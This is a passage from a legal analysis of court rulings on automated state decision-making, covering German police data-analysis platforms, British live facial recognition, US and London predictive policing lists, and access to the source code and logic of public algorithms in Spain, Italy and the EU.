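The court considered self-learning systems particularly intrusive because they can refine the profiles police officers use, or create new ones, and then combine them in later stages of an analysis. Citing the EU's Court of Justice, it warned that such systems can gradually detach from their human programming, so that nobody can properly check their results. It therefore ruled that the police may use them only with special procedural safeguards that make up for this loss of scrutiny. It also ruled that a statute allowing data analysis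 before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

Data analysis interferes more seriously with rights when it makes predictions about individuals. The court distinguished software that reports a match between a search term and a record from software that estimates how dangerous a named person is, which it called "predictive policing". If legislators want to set a lower threshold for using the software by excluding such estimates, the statute must explicitly exclude them.

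The court also treated errors as part of the interference, which is more serious if the technology often makes mistakes and nobody can find and correct them. Complex matching has high error rates, and the court suggested that the law might have to provide for state monitoring of the software's performance over time. Programs with fixed rules can also be too complex for officers or the people concerned to follow, so the concern extends beyond artificial intelligence. Software from private companies or foreign states also carries the risk that outsiders could secretly manipulate or access the data.

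The court noted that automation could prevent unequal treatment as well as amplify it. If the police search large amounts of data for statistical patterns, the law must ensure that the data is good enough and that its selection does not distort the results or discriminate. The GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* warns that the software may direct officers more often to groups that already face police discrimination, much as the SyRI claimants feared for poor neighbourhoods.

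In these passages, the court explained what a future law would need, but left open whether any particular set of safeguards would be enough for artificial intelligence. It made no findings there about hessenDATA, and did not hold that the platform was self-learning, inaccurate or biased.

### Why both laws failed

The Hesse and Hamburg laws placed almost no limits on data or methods, so they had to meet the strictest threshold, and they fell far short of it. They allowed an analysis in any "justified individual case" if it was necessary to prevent one of a long list of serious offences. The list included preparatory acts, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger.

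Hesse argued that its police were more careful than the law required. They used the platform for prevention only if they suspected that a listed offence had already taken place and expected similar offences to follow, as often happens with serial crimes. The court acknowledged that this narrowed the power but was not convinced. The police treated some fields of crime as always likely to produce further offences, without looking closely at the individual case. They also routinely assumed that all the data on the platform was suitable for every analysis. Neither the statute nor any public document set out this practice.

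Both states also pointed out that they did not use the more extreme possibilities, and that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that it must judge a law by the interferences with rights it permits, not by what the police currently do or are able to do. The Hague District Court had taken the same approach to SyRI. This standard is demanding because it holds legislators responsible for uses they may never have intended, but without it, police powers could grow with each software update without a vote in parliament. Hamburg's change of wording failed for a similar reason, because the text did not make clear how "analysis" differed from "interpretation".

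The court required legislators to set the basic limits on data and methods themselves, but did not expect them to write technical specifications. The authorities may fill in the details if they document and publish them. Publication matters more here than in most areas of law because people rarely learn that the police have analysed their data. They therefore seldom go to court, and judges get few chances to clarify vague rules.

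### Two different remedies

The court declared Hamburg's provision void. The police there had not used it and apparently had no plans to do so soon.

The court treated Hesse more leniently. It declared the provision incompatible with the constitution but left it in force until the state passed a new one, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. German law allows this if striking down a provision at once would endanger important public interests. In allowing this transition period, the judges gave weight to the platform's role in police work and to the fact that the police had not used the broadest powers the law gave them.

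In the meantime, the police had to follow conditions set by the court. They needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, physical safety or the security of the state. They had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data was suitable. They could not use data from wiretaps, phone traffic, undercover investigators, bugged homes or similarly serious intrusions.

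### New laws and new complaints

The judgment prompted more legislation than it struck down. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of new laws and bills from the federal government and the states. It notes that the court had already ruled almost three dozen times on the security authorities' information powers, and that it again demanded improvements instead of rejecting police data analysis altogether. Police in four states now use Palantir software, according to the introduction to the interview with Görlitz.

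Hesse amended its law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. The GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024, arguing that the legislature had left essential rules to the police instead of drawing clear limits itself. This is a plausible objection under the 2023 judgment, but delegation alone does not make the law unconstitutional, because the court expressly allowed the authorities to settle technical details. The question is whether the statute contains the basic limits on data and methods. The court has served the complaint on the other parties, and the law was still before it on 1 December 2026, according to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*

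In North Rhine-Westphalia, the police use Gotham on a platform called DAR. The GFF challenged the state's law in October 2022, before the judgment on Hesse and Hamburg. The state extensively amended the law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the constitutional court declined to hear the complaint. Görlitz says the amendments had made the case moot. The decision therefore leaves largely open whether the new law, which still allows the police to use Gotham, is constitutional.

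A third dispute concerns Bavaria, whose platform, VeRA, also runs on Gotham. The GFF says the Bavarian police used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis. In July 2025, with support from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, the GFF filed a complaint against the provision that now authorises VeRA. That complaint is also pending.

### Have legislatures complied?

Police argue that they need these platforms because they hold large amounts of data in separate systems. When Hesse proposed its law, the state government cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a far-right group that committed murders across Germany, as evidence that information did not flow properly between police systems. It told the court that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face growing amounts of data in many formats, and that conventional searches are too slow when an attack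 may be imminent. The court largely accepted this argument. Hesse's police used the platform in 14,000 cases a year, but that figure does not measure how often it helped them prevent a crime.

Critics say that legislators have relied on the judgment to permit data analysis while ignoring many of its conditions. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, note that the court explained at length how a law can make the analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include. They find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of these options. One possible explanation is that the files containing data on the most bystanders are also among the most useful to the police. Hesse's ministry called the case management data extremely important, and the police had deliberately included all of it because some was too new to appear in any other system.

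Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the police permanently merging data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in preparation for the analysis. He considers this merger a serious interference in its own right, and the laws unconstitutional because they set neither storage periods nor conditions for including someone. The 2023 judgment partly supports him, since it treats joining separate data as an interference and deletion periods as a way to make it less serious. But Hesse told the court that regular updates carried deletions in the source databases over to the platform. If that works reliably, the merged data should not be kept longer than the originals, though it would still include many people who had done nothing to attract police attention.

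The same dispute has reached the federal level. In 2024 an earlier government proposed similar powers in a security package, but the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. In April 2026 the current government presented new plans to let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police link and analyse large amounts of data and search for faces on the internet. The Bundestag scheduled its first debate for 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026).

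The Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September. Their views ranged from approval, sometimes with requests for changes, to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that almost all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes. Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, called the powers up to date and praised their technology-neutral wording. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP said the authorities could retrieve sensitive data only on specific occasions and under certain conditions.

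Under the 2023 judgment, a law that does not specify the method of police data analysis may allow the analysis only when there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life. Such technology-neutral wording appeals to the police because parliament does not have to amend the law whenever the software changes.

Markus Löffelmann, a professor at the federal university for public administration, told the committee that the rules on data analysis still needed basic work. He called data analysis probably the most powerful instrument legislators had had to decide on in 25 years. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, adds that the bills do not stop officers from searching everyone's records to find a few suspects, and leave open questions about discrimination, human control and legal protection. The court has not resolved all of these questions either.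 Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, considers many of the constitutional limits on artificial intelligence in police work still open, even though the EU's AI Act already classifies most such tools as high-risk.

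## Facial recognition and police prediction in Britain and the United States

German police need a specific statute before they may run software like hessenDATA over their records. British police have used live facial recognition without one, relying on their common law powers and their own policies. In 2020 appeal judges found South Wales Police's policies too loose, and in 2026 the High Court found the policy of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) precise enough. Courts have issued far fewer judgments on systems that predict crime. Two prominent disputes about lists of named people, in Florida and London, ended when the police made concessions.

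### From camera to officer

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police are looking for:

1. Officers compile a watchlist of photographs, many of them taken in custody. Software turns each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template.
2. A camera on a van or a post films the street, and the software makes a template of every face it detects.
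3. The software compares each new template with those on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score.
4. If a score exceeds a fixed threshold, the software issues an alert. If not, it deletes the passer-by's template at once.
5. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

The police can set the threshold themselves. Lowering it misses fewer people on the list but produces more false alerts. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024, so a passer-by who scores 0.62 against a wanted man's photograph would have set off an alert that spring but would not now.

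A longer watchlist also produces more false matches. In the London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), the judges, Holgate and Farbey, cite tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched about one face in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000.

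### Two days in Cardiff

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over two occasions when he believed its cameras had scanned him. The Court of Appeal set out these facts in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, decided on 11 August 2020.

On 21 December 2017, the force parked a van in a busy shopping street in Cardiff and ran its cameras for eight hours. The watchlists contained one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software found ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests.

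On 27 March 2018, the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges had joined a protest. The only match was a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the commander she was there and took no further action.

The software kept no data on people it did not match, so nobody could check whether it had processed Bridges's face. But South Wales Police accepted for pragmatic reasons that its cameras had recorded him. The force was leading a national trial of the technology, and all sides wanted early guidance from the courts.

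### Who is on the list and where the cameras go

A lower court dismissed Bridges's whole claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds and won on three. The most important was that the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law" under Article 8.

By then he accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras, but disputed that the rules limited that power clearly enough. The judges agreed that more intrusive measures need more precise rules, and placed facial recognition somewhere between ordinary police photographs and the stored DNA profiles in *S. and Marper*. The technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

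A force's own published policies can count as law for this purpose, but the Court of Appeal concluded that those of South Wales Police gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The watchlists could include suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the judges considered objective categories. They could also include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone of interest to the police. The policies set no limit on where the force could use the cameras in future. They stated only that it had used them at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas.

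The force's data protection impact assessment failed for the same reason. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires such an assessment to address the risks to people's rights, but this one assumed that the cameras would comply with Article 8. This ground added little to the ruling, since a force that fixes its policy can correct the assessment at the same time.

### The duty to look for bias

Bridges also won under the public sector equality duty, which requires British authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased against women or ethnic minorities, though he did not claim that it was.

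The lower court had seen no firm evidence of bias and thought the argument had an air of unreality. The appeal judges replied that the duty exists to make authorities look for such evidence. This reading helps claimants considerably, because they rarely have access to the software.

South Wales Police offered three answers, none of which the judges accepted:

- An officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The judges pointed out that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that this check did not tell the force whether its software was biased.
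- A police constable had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. But he knew only who had set off an alert, not the race or sex of everyone who had walked past. His figures showed that 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men, although two women with very generic features accounted for many of the false ones.
- The supplier said that it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces. It would not release the details, for commercial reasons, and the force could not rely on the supplier's assurance to discharge its own duty.

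The software deleted the data of everyone it did not match. The judges considered this privacy safeguard crucial, but it also prevented the constable from calculating error rates for different groups when the software was used in the street. A force therefore has to test the software separately, on images of people whose identities it already knows.

### Why the proportionality argument failed

The appeal judges did not need to decide whether the two deployments were proportionate, but they had heard full argument and rejected Bridges's claim that the deployments were disproportionate. The software had processed his face for a moment and discarded the result, so the effect on him was negligible. His lawyers wanted the court to count the effect on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that a negligible effect does not become weightier because many people experience it,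 and that the balance was not a matter of "simple multiplication".

This reasoning makes it hard to challenge mass scanning, whose main harm is a small intrusion on a great many people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, by contrast, counts the number of bystanders as one factor that places a measure higher on its sliding scale. Bridges had complained about the effect on himself on two particular days, but the British judges accepted that in a challenge to a general policy it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone concerned.

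The court declared that the force had breached Article 8, the Data Protection Act and the equality duty, and both sides agreed that no further remedy was necessary. South Wales Police did not appeal and later resumed using the technology.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued an arrest warrant. The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He eventually showed them a picture of his passport on his phone.

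Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met that May. The Met had already decided to review its policy and published a new one in September. The claimants then withdrew their challenge to the old policy, and the Met paid Thompson a settlement. No court has therefore ruled on the policy that applied when the police stopped him.

The claimants argued only that the new policy still left officers too much discretion. They did not argue that it was disproportionate or that the Met had breached the equality duty. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

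The new policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person will be at a location. For each situation, it lists who may be on the watchlist. A senior officer must approve every deployment in writing after considering whether it is proportionate.

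Most of the dispute concerned the crime hotspots. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one by the number of crimes there over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local police area. Officers may also use intelligence and "operational experience" to identify hotspots.

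The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that the police could place cameras at or near hotspots in 85% of London. When he counted only roads and paths, the figure was 62%. The Met put the usable parts of the hotspots at 7.6% of the city, after excluding places such as rivers and private buildings.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that a rule can be clear or vague whatever the size of the area it covers, so the percentage did not show whether officers could act on a whim. This is correct, but it does not address how much of a city the police may scan. That is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had not raised. The reasoning in *Bridges* may have discouraged them from raising it.

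The judges also rejected the argument that "operational experience" was too vague. They took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch, and officers had to apply that knowledge to a specific question about crime rates.

A harder question was whether the people on a watchlist need any connection with the place where the police use it. Some do, because the police must suspect them of a type of crime common in that hotspot. People wanted by the courts, suspects in serious crimes and certain supervised offenders can be on the list for any hotspot. The judges thought that these extra names made no difference to innocent passers-by, whom the cameras would scan anyway. The laboratory tests suggest that the names do make a difference, because a longer list produces more false alerts. The Met's lists in 2023 and 2024 held about 10,000 to 17,000 names, compared with 400 to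 800 in South Wales.

The Met recorded only 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and in four of these cases officers did not approach the person. Thompson's experience shows how much can depend on what officers do after an alert.

### Have the new policies cured the defects?

The Met's policy states who may be on a watchlist and where the cameras may go, which fills the two gaps that decided *Bridges*. The claimants could not name a specific missing safeguard. The ruling covers only this policy, so other forces cannot assume that their own rules are good enough.

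The position on bias is less certain. The Met commissioned the kind of independent test that South Wales Police had lacked. According to one of its directors, the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences by race or sex, and the claimants did not dispute this. But no court has examined whether the test satisfies the equality duty, and 12 false alerts are too few to show whether errors differ between groups when the cameras are used in the street. Thompson's lawyers also suggested that the police might use the cameras more in areas with many ethnic minority residents, but did not develop this into a separate legal challenge, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026).

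Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues stress that the case concerned the contents of the policy, not whether officers follow it. The judges saw signs that the Met had used identical watchlists in different places, but could not rule on this because of how the claimants had prepared the case. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also argues that the narrow claim left significant questions unanswered. A challenge to a particular deployment, or to the proportionality of the whole policy, could still succeed.

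Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision was "set to be appealed". Meanwhile, the Met has expanded its use of the technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that in June the Met announced plans for cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho, after a six-month trial in Croydon. During the trial, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) lists plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December.

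In November the Met also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use their mobile devices to identify people, according to Privacy International (2026). The High Court reviewed a policy for dedicated cameras at approved locations, so it probably did not settle what rules should apply when an individual officer chooses whose face to scan.

### Pasco County's list of future offenders

Whereas police use facial recognition to find people they already want, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, tried to predict who would commit crimes. In 2020, the *Tampa Bay Times* reported that the office's software gave residents points for their criminal histories, including arrests that had not led to a conviction and cases in which they were only suspects. Analysts used the scores and their own judgment to choose whom deputies should watch.

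Almost 1,000 people were on the lists over five years, and at least one in ten was under 18. Deputies repeatedly visited them at home, usually without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. They went looking for one 15-year-old at least 21 times. They also questioned relatives and fined families for offences such as tall grass or missing house numbers. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

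Four residents sued in federal court in March 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. One had been on the list as a teenager, and the other three were parents of people the deputies were watching. They relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. A police officer may walk up to a front door and knock, as any visitor may, but this does not entitle officers to keep returning, surround the house or refuse to leave. The residents also argued that the deputies had punished parents for their children's conduct, violating the First Amendment's protection of family relationships, and had denied them due process.

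This approach avoided most of the difficulties claimants face with secret software. The residents could describe what deputies had done at their doors, so they did not have to prove that the score was inaccurate.

The case ended in December 2024, shortly before trial. The sheriff's office admitted that it had violated the residents' constitutional rights, agreed to pay $105,000 and promised not to revive the programme, which it had already stopped.

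Most authorities settle without accepting fault, so this admission is unusual, and it is useful evidence of what happened. But the settlement, like those over Robodebt, set no precedent, so it does not create the "clearly established" right that the claimants in *Cahoo* lacked. Most importantly, it left open whether a sheriff may calculate such scores at all. Another county could keep a similar list, send fewer deputies and argue that the Pasco case does not apply.

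### The London gangs matrix

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) created its Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, after the 2011 London riots. Officers scored each person on the harm they were thought likely to cause and marked them red, amber or green. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the matrix held 3,806 people, 78% of whom were Black. Later that year the UK's data protection regulator found serious breaches of data protection law, partly because the Met did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders.

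The civil rights group Liberty brought a judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix on behalf of the campaign group UNJUST and Awate Suleiman, a musician who had struggled to find out whether he was on it. In November 2022, before the hearing, the Met conceded that its operation of the matrix breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed to remove most of the people on the matrix, including more than 1,000 whom it considered low risk. It abandoned the matrix in February 2024 and introduced a new system for assessing violent offenders.

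As in Pasco County, the concession helped far more people than the claimants. It also meant that no court ruled on the claim that the matrix discriminated against Black people, or explained what a lawful list would look like. Other police forces therefore got no guidance comparable to the two specific questions that *Bridges* gave them to answer in their policies.

### Why predictions about places rarely reach judgment

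Other systems predict where crime will happen. PredPol, a product that police in Los Angeles and Kent once used, marked small squares on a map for officers to patrol. These forecasts have attracted as much criticism as lists of people, but they have led to very few court rulings.

One reason is that people seldom have a decision to challenge. The defendant in *State v. Loomis* could challenge his own sentence, while a resident of a square marked by the software sees only more police cars. If an officer stops her, a court will ask whether that officer had reasonable suspicion. The US Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, though an officer may take it into account. The court can therefore rule on the stop without examining the software that sent the officer there.

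A resident who wants a court to end the forecasts altogether must also show that they are likely to cause the resident future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had choked seek an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. Discrimination claims under the US Constitution are difficult too, since claimants must prove that the authorities intended to discriminate, not just that patrols were unequal.

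Secrecy makes predictive policing harder to challenge in court, because people rarely know that a forecast influenced a patrol. In 2016 the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, asked New York's police for records about predictive policing. It had to sue to get them, and a judge didn't order the department to release some of the records until the end of 2017.

Many programmes have also ended before a case against them could reach trial. Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018. Los Angeles did the same in 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz in California banned predictive policing that year. Courts will usually not issue an order against a programme that no longer exists. The Pasco case continued after the programme ended because the residents could also claim compensation for what deputies had done to them.

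The Met's hexagons are nearly an exception. The Met uses them to decide, based on past crimes, where to send police next, and they reached the High Court because the Met had published the rule and used it to place cameras. But the judges examined whether the rule was clear, not whether the scores were accurate or fair to the people who live in the hotspots.

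## Access to source code and explanations in Spain, Italy and the European Union

Someone who suspects that a government program is wrong may first have to sue for the information needed to prove it, as the Brennan Center did in New York. In Spain, the foundation Civio fought such a dispute for seven years over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. On 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the program's source code, the instructions its developers wrote. Italy's highest administrative court considered similar questions in 2019, in cases about an algorithm that assigned teachers to posts. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people may learn about an automated score.

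### How BOSCO decides

Spanish law gives "vulnerable consumers" an electricity discount, the *bono social*. Until the end of 2026, the discount is 42.5%, or 57.5% for people in more severe hardship, according to Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026). Most applicants must have an income below a threshold that depends on household size and circumstances such as disability. Large families and pensioners on the minimum state pension qualify for the basic discount whatever their income.

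People apply to an electricity supplier, not to the government. According to the Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) judgment *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the supplier then enters the household's details into BOSCO, a program the energy ministry launched in November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against official records, including tax and social security data, and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements. The supplier has to follow this result.

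BOSCO gives no reason for a refusal unless it was unable to complete the check. This keeps the supplier from seeing personal data it does not need, but it also leaves the applicant with no way to learn the reason. Applicants who disagree can complain to a consumer service. In November 2024 Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under the GDPR, rejecting the view that the program was only a lookup tool.

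### The errors and the request for the code

People who already received the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the free software campaign group FSFE, reports that close to 1.5 million people were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the earlier scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives somewhat different figures and blames the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections, as well as the software. Neither set of figures shows how many people BOSCO wrongly turned down.

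Several rejected applicants contacted Civio, including a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. According to FSFE, she was entitled to the discount as a pensioner even if her income exceeded the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also found that the program required consent forms from large families, although the regulation did not.

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal under Spanish law. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, the body that handles complaints about such refusals, ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. The council found the ministry's security arguments unsupported, but accepted that copyright protected the code.

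The ministry then supplied a "functional analysis" of what the program does and a list of typical applicants with the result BOSCO should give for each. A Madrid court decided in December 2021 that these documents were enough. It reasoned that the legality of a refusal depended on the regulation, not the software, and that rejected applicants could still prove that they met the requirements.

The National Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024, relying heavily on a report by the official in charge of the ministry's computer systems. The official warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws and might then reach records of people's income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted a less alarming risk on the official's list, that intruders might use the ministry's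 computers to mine cryptocurrency.

### Access to information as a constitutional right

Article 105(b) of the Spanish constitution requires parliament to regulate public access to official records. The Tribunal Supremo held that it also gives people a right they can enforce against the authorities. Spanish law classes this right as constitutional but not "fundamental", so it lacks the special protection the constitution gives to rights such as freedom of expression. Even so, an authority may restrict access only on grounds listed in a statute. Courts must read those grounds narrowly and decide whether a refusal is proportionate in each case.

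The judges said this right was especially important for BOSCO because the program decided, without giving reasons, whether people in need received a social benefit. They added that any mistake in the program would have a "multiplier effect", and that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

The court rejected one of Civio's arguments, that BOSCO was really a regulation translated into computer language and therefore could not be protected by copyright. It treated BOSCO as an ordinary copyrighted program. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and those purposes carried little weight here because the state had created BOSCO to perform a public duty and was not trying to sell it.

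This reasoning would be harder to apply to software that a government buys. The company behind Houston's teacher scores, for example, made its money from its secret algorithms. A Spanish court would still have to weigh the company's interests against the public's, but the company would have much more to lose from disclosure than the energy ministry did.

### The security objection

The Supreme Court could not reopen the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried security risks, but it could review what they had concluded from that finding. It found that they had not weighed those risks against the public interest at all. An expert report from the National Cryptologic Centre, a government cybersecurity body, had stated that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if a risk common to all software justified a refusal, nobody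 could ever obtain the code of a public program.

They added that outside experts can find flaws and help correct them, and that a ministry that expects scrutiny has more reason to build a secure program. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its app for tracing infections during the pandemic. BOSCO's code also contained none of the applicants' personal data, which the program kept separately.

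The court was less convincing when it said the remaining risk was confined to a narrow task. The ministry's official had warned about the databases connected to BOSCO, which hold far more than data on electricity discounts. But he did not identify any particular weakness in the program. If there was one, repairing it would have been much better than keeping the code secret.

The judges also found that the ministry's two documents were not an adequate substitute for the source code. A functional analysis describes what a program is meant to do, but Civio wanted to know whether the code did it. Suppose the regulation grants the discount to anyone who has a low income or receives the minimum pension, but a programmer writes only the income test. The functional analysis could be correct even though the program rejects every pensioner above the income limit. A list of test cases would reveal the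 mistake only if it included such a pensioner and recorded the program's actual output.

### The order and the wait for the code

The Tribunal Supremo annulled the Transparency Council's decision, declared that Civio had a right to BOSCO's source code and ordered the government to provide it. It did not rule that BOSCO was unlawful, give any rejected applicant the discount or order the government to publish the code for everyone. In its reasoning, the court suggested safeguards such as a signed promise to use the code only for limited purposes or a duty of confidentiality. The order includes none of these, so the parties could still disagree about whether Civio may publish the code.

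The judgment requires transparency when automated systems decide on people's rights, but holds only that this may sometimes include access to source code, after a court has weighed the interests in each case. Civio went further, announcing that the ruling now applied to any algorithm used by public administrations that affects citizens. The Transparency Council had already changed its general position on access to algorithms in the same direction as the judgment, and had withdrawn from the case before the Supreme Court hearing.

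At the end of 2025 the government still had not delivered the code, according to Civio's management report, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. The case documents on Civio's page *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis and the test cases, but not the code. There appears to be no public account yet of the code's contents, so it is unclear whether BOSCO has errors beyond those applicants reported.

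France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 counts source code among the government documents that authorities must release in certain circumstances, though FSFE notes that French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to obtain the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates. The app makes no decisions about its users, so the case is weak evidence of how Dutch courts would treat a program like BOSCO.

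### Italy's teachers

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts after a school reform in 2015. Some teachers were sent hundreds of kilometres from home. They complained that lower-ranked colleagues had got the places they wanted, and nobody could tell them why. The ministry offered only a description of how the algorithm worked, but in 2017 an administrative court in Rome ordered it to give a teachers' union the source code.

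The cases that reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, concerned the assignments themselves. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, the court welcomed the use of software for large, standardised procedures, but held that an algorithm is subject to the same principles as any other administrative act. People had to be able to know the rule it applied, and judges to review that rule in full. The court found the procedure unlawful because nobody could understand how the software had distributed the posts.

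The Council of State developed this into three requirements in judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019, drawing largely on the GDPR:

1. The rule must be knowable. This covers who designed the algorithm, how they developed it, what data it uses and what it gives priority to. The authority must also explain the technical formula in terms of the legal rule behind it, so that people who cannot read code can follow it.
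2. The algorithm must not be the sole basis of the decision. Someone must be able to check its result and confirm or overrule it.
3. The algorithm must not discriminate. The authority has to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors that put particular groups at a disadvantage.

These requirements go further than the Spanish judgment because failing to meet them can invalidate the decision, not just entitle someone to documents. BOSCO would probably have failed the second requirement, since suppliers had no power to overrule the program. Applicants could complain only after they were refused, and they had to do so without knowing what had gone wrong.

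The Council of State was also stricter about trade secrets. It held that companies supplying software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency this requires. This answers the objection that a government cannot disclose software it does not own, since the government can require disclosure in the contract. The ruling is less helpful when an authority has already bought software on other terms, though a court could still annul decisions made with it.

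### What a person may learn about a score

The EU case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract worth €10 a month. The reason was an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency gave CK some information, but an Austrian court found it inadequate. When the authority responsible for enforcing that ruling refused to act, CK went to court again, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

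In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. It may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might explain that someone would have passed the credit check with one late payment instead of three.

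Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

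The defendant was a company, but the same article of the GDPR binds public authorities, except where special rules apply, as in criminal investigations. The article matters most when software makes the decision by itself. The court had already held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that producing a score can count as such a decision. The Spanish data protection agency had classified BOSCO's decisions as automated in this sense, so rejected applicants should be able to demand an explanation of their own result.

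The Tribunal Supremo pointed out that this duty to explain differs from a duty to release source code. In the retired widow's case, the ministry could truthfully tell her that her income was too high and that BOSCO would have accepted a lower one. She would then know how the program had reached its result, but might not realise that it had not taken her pension into account. An expert with the code could find the missing rule and show that its absence affected everyone in her position, but could not tell from the code alone what data BOSCO had used about her.

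### What code reveals about a trained model

Source code is valuable in these cases because the programs apply fixed rules. Anyone who can read the code can compare it with the regulation line by line. In a trained model, most of what determines the result is in the weights, the numbers that the model learned from past cases, rather than in the code.

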